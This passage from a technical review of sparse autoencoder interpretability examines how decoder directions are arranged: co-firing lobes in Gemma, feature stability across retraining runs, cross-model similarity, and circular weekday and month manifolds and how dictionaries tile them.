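The classifier did better. Its graph runs from 0.5, the chance level for two groups, to about 0.8. Its task was easier than clustering by cosine, which had to find the same division without being given any lobes. The classifier was given the lobes of most features and could search all 2,304 dimensions for a boundary between them. A classifier can also succeed when there are no separate clusters. If the features formed one continuous cloud with code at one end and prose at the other, a flat boundary through the middle would predict the lobes well. So the evidence is better for lobes as different sides of one cloud than as groups separated by empty space.

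Other work suggests that positions capture only part of how features are related. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) grouped features of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, by which tokens appear together around their strong activations. It found families for punctuation, particular languages and scripts, and code-like templates that clustering by decoder cosine didn't recover. The paper used synthetic text and presents the work as a proof of concept.

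### Topics of documents, not districts of a city

Lobes are far coarser than the neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet. There are only two or three, each with thousands of features, so a feature for Alcatraz would probably share a lobe with features for cookery and divorce. Neither test can detect any order inside a lobe. If we swapped the decoder vectors of the Alcatraz and divorce features, each lobe would still contain the same set of positions, so both scores would stay the same. Even scattering every San Francisco feature at random through the prose lobe would leave the result at 954 standard deviations.

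In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested neighbours more directly by finding each feature's closest features by cosine similarity and calculating the phi coefficient for each pair. Phi was higher for closer neighbours than for more distant ones or randomly chosen features, though the effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. These results support the idea that individual neighbours are related, but the comparison with random features is a weak test, since two code features will tend to fire together whatever they represent within code. Comparing each neighbour with a random feature from the same lobe would control for this.

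The coarseness comes partly from the method. Blocks of 256 tokens favour differences between kinds of document, and The Pile contains a lot of code. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts co-firing within single sentences of a biology textbook. Features for inheritance, biotechnology, hormones and breathing formed separate regions of the network, with some separation between the four subchapters on breathing. Because the network is built from co-firing, it shows that finer groups exist in the firing patterns, but not whether the decoder vectors form the same groups.

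One theory of sparse autoencoders would also lead us to expect broad topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) starts from a statistical model in which each text is a mixture of themes and derives the autoencoder's training objective from it. It concludes that features are thematic components rather than directions for steering a model. Golden Gate Claude shows that some features can steer a model, but the thematic account fits the lobes well.

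### Parallelograms and word length

Li and colleagues also looked for structure on a much smaller scale. Unlike their cosine, the difference between two vectors might show how their concepts are related. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four points form a parallelogram. If the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid. The researchers named both shapes crystals.

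To look for relations among SAE features, researchers clustered the differences between pairs of feature vectors. Each cluster should correspond to one relation, such as "capital of", but the search found mostly noise.

To find out why, they examined Gemma's own activations in an early layer instead of the features, using word pairs with known relations. The differences between the paired words' activations varied mainly with word length, or more exactly the length of a word's last token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one axis stands for "capital of", and every capital is 5 units from its country along it, while a second axis counts letters. Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria and Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland, so the steps from country to capital are (5, −1) and (5, −7). The cosine between these steps is only 0.73, although the relation is the same, and removing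 the second axis raises it to 1.

Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer. But the method needs labels showing which word pairs belong to which relation, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it can very easily separate a small number of labelled examples. A convincing test would apply the chosen directions to new word pairs, but Li and colleagues don't report one. The clear shapes also come from activations for words. It remains uncertain whether the SAE features themselves form parallelograms, and in the revised paper the researchers say only that they "may be revealed" in this way.

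### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues tested whether the cloud of points formed by all the decoder vectors is round by measuring the variance along each of its principal axes. In a round cloud these variances, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, would be nearly equal. In Gemma they fall off roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle of the model. The slope is −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The variance along the first axis is therefore about nine times that along the hundredth at layer 12, and about three times at the other two layers.

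The uneven shape slightly raises the cosines expected by chance. The researchers fitted the slope to the 100 largest axes. If the same slope held for all 2,304 axes, the cloud would behave like a round one with about 1,200 dimensions, and the typical chance cosine would rise from 0.02 to about 0.03. A cosine of 0.3 would still be about ten standard deviations from zero.

A stretched cloud can still be smooth, with no clusters in it. The researchers therefore used the distances between near neighbours to estimate the cloud's entropy, which is lower when points bunch together. They subtracted this estimate from the entropy of a smooth Gaussian cloud stretched in the same way, and called the difference clustering entropy. The Gaussian cloud is a stricter baseline than random directions because it accounts for the overall shape.

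Their account of the result is hard to follow. A larger difference should mean more clustering, but they describe the middle layers as both strongly clustered and having reduced clustering entropy. These descriptions are consistent only if "clustering entropy" here means the entropy of the cloud itself. If so, features cluster most in the middle of the model, where Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract features in Sonnet.

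### How much the autoencoder contributes

The power law is much weaker in Gemma's activations than in the SAE features. Activations and features are different kinds of object, so their point clouds needn't have the same shape, but the difference could mean that the autoencoder creates some of the structure. Li and colleagues write that they "have not explained *why* this structure forms".

Training an autoencoder can make co-firing features overlap even if the model keeps them at right angles. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this on artificial data with five features at right angles. On average two were active at a time, and the first tended to fire with each of the other four. An autoencoder limited to two active features per input recovered all five directions exactly. With a limit of 1.8, each of the other four learned directions also included a component of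 the first feature. When the first feature instead tended not to fire with the others, that component was negative.

The training objective rewards this mixing. In a larger example, 11 features were active on average, but the autoencoder could use only 5. The mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Mixing can also bring together features that have no direct connection. If two features at right angles each absorb 0.3 of a third feature, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.08, which is four standard deviations from zero for random directions in a space the size of Gemma's.

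With only 41 active features per token, the dictionary that Li and colleagues used is probably sparse enough for this mixing to matter. For autoencoders of the same type at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the least overlap between decoder vectors at roughly 250 to 300 active features. They caution that this measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, but 41 is far below that range. The mixing might also help explain why phi matched the positions best. Phi is the correlation between two features' firing, and in the artificial data, correlation determined which directions mixed.

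The random directions in the second test don't address this problem. Li and colleagues substituted them after the real autoencoder had determined which features fire together, so any overlap created in training still counts in favour of the match. A fairer baseline would be an autoencoder whose decoder vectors start random and stay fixed while the rest of it trains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained such models on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for other purposes, and the lobe test could be run on them.

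They also noticed that decoder vectors in ordinary training stay near their random starting values. If this is true of Gemma Scope, it would have the opposite effect, because the leftover randomness would add noise to the positions and make the match look weaker than it is in the model.

A simpler check would be to repeat the lobe test on a less sparse dictionary. Gemma Scope includes one for the same layer, with about 16,000 features and an average of 176 active per token, which Li and colleagues used elsewhere in their paper. If the match between co-firing and position were much weaker there, the sparsity of the first dictionary would be the likely cause of the original match. If the match persisted, there would be stronger evidence that Gemma itself gives co-firing features similar directions.

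## Dictionaries trained more than once: which neighbourhoods return

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random vectors, and different starting vectors can lead to different dictionaries. A neighbourhood in one dictionary could therefore reflect the language model itself or only that training run. One test is to train the autoencoder again from new random vectors and compare the two dictionaries.

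In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both runs used the same text in the same order. They then matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

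Some of the features that didn't return had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1, yet its partner in the other run was almost at right angles to it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders with some of their vectors held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A dictionary with random decoder vectors has random neighbourhoods, even if people can name most of its features.

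Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, the kind used for Claude 3 Sonnet, agreed more between runs, so the 30% figure may be too low for the features around the Golden Gate Bridge. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and Sonnet's largest had 34 million features. Researchers at Google DeepMind also told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so comparing dictionaries within that collection can't show how much Li and colleagues' results depend on the starting vectors.

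### Crowded features come back more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether features in dense neighbourhoods return more or less often than isolated ones when a dictionary is retrained. They used Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, and trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on activations from the middle of the model. They tried 64, 128 and 256 active features per token, with three random starts for each setting.

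A feature counted as stable if it had a match with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all the other runs, and unstable if it had no such match in any of them. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3% when 256 were active. Most features in the 256 setting never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

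Lim and colleagues measured crowding as a feature's mean cosine to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They then tested how well crowding and five other measures from a single training run distinguished stable features from unstable ones. They scored this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If three stable features have crowding of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and two unstable ones have 0.3 and 0.1, the stable feature ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

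| Measurement, used alone | AUROC with 64 active features |
|---|---|
| Crowding | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the feature is removed | 0.802 |
| Mean strength when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 |

Crowding did far better than firing frequency but only slightly better than two measures of how much a feature contributes. All six measures together scored 0.869. Without crowding, the score fell to 0.837, so crowding adds some information that the others lack.

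Features in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to find an isolated direction, because nothing nearby could replace it, while in a crowded region the autoencoder could learn any of many similar directions.

### Is it the same feature or a lucky match?

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts, which attract features in every run. But the matches could also arise by chance. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose match. If a region contains many features in every run, a feature there could match one from another run without representing the same thing.

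As a first check, the researchers rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves all the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the first. No pair then reached 0.7. When they instead labelled the closest matches as stable, in the same proportion as before, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance. So density alone doesn't produce the effect. However, the rotation also moves the crowded regions away from each other, so this check can't rule out chance matches within a region that both runs share.

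Lim and colleagues' second check does address this by comparing, token by token, when the matched features fired. The median correlation was 0.90 with either 64 or 128 active features per token. With 64, it was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. For a feature's second-best match in the other run, the median was at most 0.03. A lucky match would have had a correlation closer to that of the second-best match, so most matched pairs are probably the same feature.

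The median correlation between a stable feature and its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary was also at most 0.03. This is compatible with the link between closeness and co-firing in Gemma, because Li and colleagues measured that link over blocks of text, not single tokens.

Crowding measures whether a feature returns, not whether its neighbours return with it. If a feature does return, its neighbourhood is likely to return too, at least in part. Suppose two neighbours have a cosine of 0.3, and each returns in a new run with a cosine of 0.8 to its old direction. If their directions change independently, the new cosine between them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.19, which is weaker but still more than four standard deviations from zero in 512 dimensions. The order of the nearest neighbours could easily change, though, and Lim and colleagues didn't check whether the same ten neighbours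 returned.

A neighbourhood that returns could also be an artefact of training. The artificial overlap that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in overly sparse autoencoders comes from the data and the training objective, so it could recur even when the starting vectors differ. Lim and colleagues' results fit this worry, because their sparser dictionaries were more stable and also had decoder vectors that were more similar to each other. Their runs also used the training data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

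### Regions that return when single features don't

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often.

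The unstable features didn't return individually, but they tended to lie in the same part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one dictionary's unstable features varied, and these directions accounted for the unstable features of other dictionaries nearly as well. This is much looser agreement than a returning neighbourhood, because the shared region has an effective dimension of around 60% of the full space. The figure for the stable features is 80%.

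A region can return in another run with different features because there may be many equally good ways to divide it. If activations vary evenly in three dimensions, any three axes at right angles describe them equally well. One run could learn an axis at equal angles to the three axes from another run. Its cosine with each of them would be only 0.58, so it would have no match at the 0.7 threshold.

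Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 features in a single plane and gave each of the other 80 its own direction. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the 20 in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing. The experiment shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

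The result for the plane need not contradict the finding that crowded features are more stable, even though 20 directions in a plane are certainly crowded. The two studies measure different things, and a set of features can occupy fewer dimensions overall while each keeps its distance from its nearest neighbours. The artificial plane is also an extreme case, because its 20 features share two dimensions and the autoencoder cannot distinguish most of their combinations.

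Which features an autoencoder learns may hardly matter for results that depend on the region as a whole. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used three random starts to repeat its experiments on how well autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar text. The results were nearly identical, even though the features differed.

### Neighbours that are copies

A neighbourhood can seem to contain many distinct features because the dictionary contains the same direction several times. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested more than 600 autoencoders and counted two features as redundant if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

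One pair came from a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Pythia 160M. The first feature fired on "the", the second on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine was 0.74, but they fired on the same token only 7 times, though one fired 316 times in total and the other 57. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, the effects on the output were almost the same (cosine 0.94). Both made the word "aim" more likely in their test prompts. The autoencoder may have split a single direction by context.

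Copies probably don't explain the crowding result, because Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their dictionaries, and a single copy would be only one of the ten neighbours averaged. Copies are more of a problem when counting related neighbours on a map.

Zhang and Wang also compared decoder cosines with the similarity of the features' written descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.42, where 1 would mean that both measures rank pairs of features identically. Closeness therefore carries information about meaning across many dictionaries, but a correlation of this size still allows many close features to have different descriptions and many distant features to have similar ones.

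### The same test on an untrained model

Even if every run found the same neighbourhoods, they might come from the text and the architecture rather than anything the language model had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a related possibility by training autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In the larger models, another language model could describe these features about as well as features from trained models. When they instead replaced the input for each occurrence of a token with fresh random noise, the descriptions' scores fell nearly to chance.

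The features from random models were simpler, though. They mostly fired on one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The result means that a good description of a feature isn't evidence that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues say it doesn't rule out that autoencoders learn more from trained models.

Heap and colleagues didn't measure distances between features, so their experiment leaves open whether random models have neighbourhoods of related concepts. They might, because even with random weights a transformer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so words from the same passage could end up with partly similar activations. A direct test would compare how related neighbouring features are in trained and random models.

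Stability distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had good descriptions. The drop suggests that training gives the model structure that autoencoders can find repeatedly, and it is better evidence for this than the descriptions are.

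### Do different models have the same neighbours?

Directions in two language models can't be compared by cosine, because each model has its own axes and often a different number of dimensions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by pairing features that fired on the same tokens. They then checked whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two dictionaries.

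The comparison used two measures. SVCCA finds combinations of dimensions in each space that rise and fall together across the paired features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is closer to a test of neighbourhoods, because it correlates the distances between all pairs of features in one dictionary with the corresponding distances in the other. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The two arrangements are clearly related, but the low RSA score means that the distances themselves agree only weakly.

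These scores also come from a favourable selection of feature pairs. Lan and colleagues removed features for punctuation and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared a word among their top five, which typically left about 20% of pairs. Features for particular topics often matched well. In two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 emotion features, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Country features passed the same test in Pythia but not in two Gemma models. They found very little similarity between a trained Pythia model and a random one, although only 1% of pairs remained after the selection.

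Other researchers compare how models arrange data points rather than features. They give two models the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. Much of this work concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images.

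In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Some scores rise automatically when models have more dimensions, and taking the best match among many layers raises them further. Gröger et al. corrected for this by shuffling which image went with which caption, recalculating the score many times, and counting only similarity above what shuffling usually produced.

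Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with text. One global measure compares the similarities among all the inputs in the two models. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A local measure gives the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More able language models therefore shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between inputs did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

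Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the original claim requires nearly complete agreement, while neighbour overlap is one of the least demanding tests of agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the apparent agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations, and recommends looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

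Agreement between language models may extend further. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared activations for the same words in 23 models from six families. It still found shared arrangements when using a global measure with Gröger and colleagues' correction. It also found that context changed a word's activation less if the word had many close neighbours in word2vec, an older set of word vectors learned from co-occurrence. The correlations were modest, between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models reported in detail.

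Hu and colleagues studied words, whereas Lim and colleagues studied the stability of crowded features, which are directions in a dictionary. Two models could place every word in the same arrangement while their autoencoders divided that arrangement into different features, so similar word arrangements don't by themselves imply stable features. Lim and colleagues call the parallel with Gröger and colleagues' work an analogy, not a direct test.

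## Days of the week: neighbours that are parts of one shape

The days of the week show how a sparse autoencoder can split one shape into several features. In some language models, the activations for the days lie in calendar order around a circle. Each feature is a single direction, which can't represent a circle, so the autoencoder has to cover the circle with several features. Some of these will be close neighbours, although each may represent only part of the circle.

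*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when something with several dimensions counts as a single feature. It is reducible, and so not a single feature, if rotating the axes can separate it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Dog breeds might each have their own direction, with only one active at a time.

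A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other however we rotate the axes. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point with a horizontal position of 1 must have a vertical position of 0, while a point with a horizontal position of 0 must have a vertical position of 1 or −1.

### Searching clusters for circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first clustered the decoder vectors by cosine similarity. The simplest version of their method links every pair of vectors whose similarity is above a threshold and treats all vectors connected by a chain of links as one cluster. They then reconstructed activations using only the features in one cluster, skipping tokens on which none of those features fired.

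This gives a cloud of points for each cluster. The researchers viewed each cloud along its principal components, which are the directions in which its points vary most, ordered from most variation to least.

Two scores measure whether the cloud breaks into parts. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between two axes across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

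In GPT-2, the search found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral, it found circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the concept was active, so the full shape is more like a cone.

Engels and colleagues had picked out the three GPT-2 clusters by eye. Among 1,000 clusters, the scores ranked days 9th, months 28th and years 15th, but another way of combining the scores put months 105th. The scores narrow the search, but people still have to inspect the clusters. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

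### How straight directions cover a curve

Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has eight directions spaced evenly around it. Adjacent directions are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.71. Directions two steps apart are at right angles, and opposite ones have a cosine of −1. The features can cover the circle in overlapping stretches, which researchers call tiling. Each stretch spans 90 degrees and is centred on its feature's direction, so a point between two adjacent directions activates both features, and their relative strengths give its position.

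Four directions at right angles could reconstruct every point, but a point midway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. With eight directions the highest total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Adding features therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, though by less and less. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows more generally that this type of penalty favours using more directions than are needed to span a feature's space.

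The example also shows why clustering by cosine can group all eight directions together, and how a small change in the threshold can make it fail. With a threshold of 0.7, each direction links to its two neighbours, and these links connect all eight into one cluster, including directions that are opposite each other. None of them link if the threshold is raised to 0.75, so the clustering produces eight separate features.

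Place cells in an animal's brain cover a room in a similar way. Each fires when the animal is in one part of the room, and the parts overlap. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found features like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters are in the current line. Ten features cover the counts from 1 to 150. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and two or three are active at a time.

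The average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve is a manifold, a smooth curve or surface along which a quantity varies. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's position in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model broke the line in a different place. They treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation.

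If tiling keeps lowering the loss, an autoencoder could spend most of its features on a few common manifolds and miss rarer concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* simulates this with one very common manifold and many ordinary features of decreasing frequency. In the simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features represented only 3 million different things. This happens when the gains from finer tiling shrink more slowly than the gains from adding rarer features.

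The same paper gives a reason to doubt that real dictionaries are this wasteful. When points on its artificial manifolds also varied in strength, and so in distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, and a boundary that isolates a short stretch of the circle at one strength cuts off a different amount at another. For example, a line 0.71 from the centre cuts off 90 degrees of a circle of radius 1, 139 degrees of a circle of radius 2, and none of a circle of radius 0.5.

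GPT-2's weekday cluster is cone-shaped, which shows that real features vary in strength, but the paper leaves open how much of a real dictionary is wasted on tiling.

### Does the model calculate with the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". GPT-2 has both circles but fails almost every problem, so having the circles isn't enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

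| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear probe that predicts the starting day's position on the circle from the top five principal components. They moved that position to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, which removed other information about the original day. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the correct one for the new starting day almost as well as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about that day.

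The circle from the SAE cluster worked too. The researchers measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the intervention succeeded. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.01 with the cluster's circle and −2.58 with one fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers reused both circles at layer 6, the cluster's circle averaged −2.32 and the fitted one only 0.03. The plane found from the cluster therefore affects the output and carries over to a nearby layer.

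These interventions show that the circle carries the starting day, but the calculation may happen elsewhere. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. Copying from month questions into addition problems produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

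The model does the addition at layer 18, using 28 neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums. A circle for the answer appears reliably only at layers 22 to 25. These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the starting day changes one of the numbers in the sum. But at least for Llama 3.1 8B, they count against the stronger claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

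### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes a multi-dimensional feature as a continuous collection of rays from the origin. Each ray has a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", and distance along it represents strength. The same shape could also be a set of separate features that occur together. Olah suggests that continuity would favour the first description, for instance if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

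Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found further evidence through steering in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation along this curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

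The geometry of a circle explains the jumps. When seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, days three steps apart are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer, on average, to those the model produces without intervention than steering along a straight line did.

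Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the gaps between days have any meaning, and found little sign that they do. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

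Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either. The activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, not along the arc between the two days. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

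Gupta and colleagues also explain the smooth steering result, which Wurgaft and colleagues got by intervening at layer 28, close to the output. With an intervention at layer 2, the output changed in steps instead, barely changing near each day and changing rapidly between days. Smooth outputs from a late intervention therefore don't show that the representation itself is continuous.

The days look like seven distinct states arranged in calendar order, so it would be reasonable for an autoencoder to have one feature per day. This may not hold for quantities like colour or age, which Gupta and colleagues didn't test. Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous manifold, because every count along the curve occurs in real text.

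### Dictionaries that learn whole shapes

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how five types of autoencoder divide up manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold. At the other extreme, which they call shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different features.

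The real dictionaries fell between the two, in a state the researchers call dilution. Many partly redundant features shared each manifold, and reconstruction kept improving well after there were more features than the manifold had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five similarity measures for finding features that belong to the same manifold, testing them on three features each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosine failed to separate the three groups. Two measures based on firing worked best: the probability that one feature fires given that another does, and the pairwise strengths in an Ising model. The Ising model estimates the direct connection between two features after allowing for how often each fires and for the activity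 of the others. Strong negative connections are useful too, because features for different stretches of a manifold exclude each other.

The test used only nine features, and cosine clustering did find the circles in GPT-2. But cosine similarity can miss parts of a manifold, as it does for directions two steps apart in the eight-feature example.

Another approach builds dictionaries from blocks of several directions. A block-sparse featurizer limits how many blocks are active but lets the activation take any position within an active block, so a whole circle can occupy one block. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data made by summing known manifolds and straight lines. The block matching each component recovered 93% to 97% of its variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE.

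They then applied the method to vision models. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. An ordinary SAE divides these orientations among many features, but a single block covered all the orientations. In DINOv3, a newer vision model from Meta, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16.

Blocks can still split a manifold. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained ten block dictionaries on the same artificial data. Some manifolds split, nearly always in two, and which ones split varied between runs. The blocks still recovered 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for an ordinary SAE, or 65% after the researchers grouped the SAE's features by their firing. When manifolds tended to occur together, the grouped SAE fell to 59% while the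 blocks stayed at 77%. Making overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of components recovered well from 77% to 90%.

### Counting the Golden Gate neighbours

The number of features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature can differ from the number of concepts there. The eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary could represent eleven concepts, or fewer if the autoencoder has split some concepts across several features. The count can also be too low, because even that dictionary lacks features for many rarer concepts.

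Measuring how many dimensions the decoder vectors span can help distinguish features for separate concepts from features that tile a manifold. Eight features that tile a circle lie in a plane. If eight features instead each mix a shared San Francisco direction with a direction of their own, they span eight dimensions, even though every pair has a cosine of 0.5.

Firing patterns also help show whether neighbouring features are parts of one shape. A line has only one character count at a time, so features for distant counts don't fire together, and neighbouring features take over from each other as the count rises. Features for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, by contrast, can fire separately or together. Exclusion alone doesn't prove continuity, though, because "Monday" and "Thursday" also exclude each other on a single token.

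The strongest test of whether features are parts of one shape is whether the space between them has meaning. If it does, ordinary text should produce activations there, and moving an activation through that space in an early layer should change the output gradually. For landmarks, the obvious property to test is location. If the San Francisco features together form a map of the city, a place halfway between two landmarks should have an activation between theirs, even if the dictionary has no feature for that place.

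## A model that compresses word lists: why related features overlap

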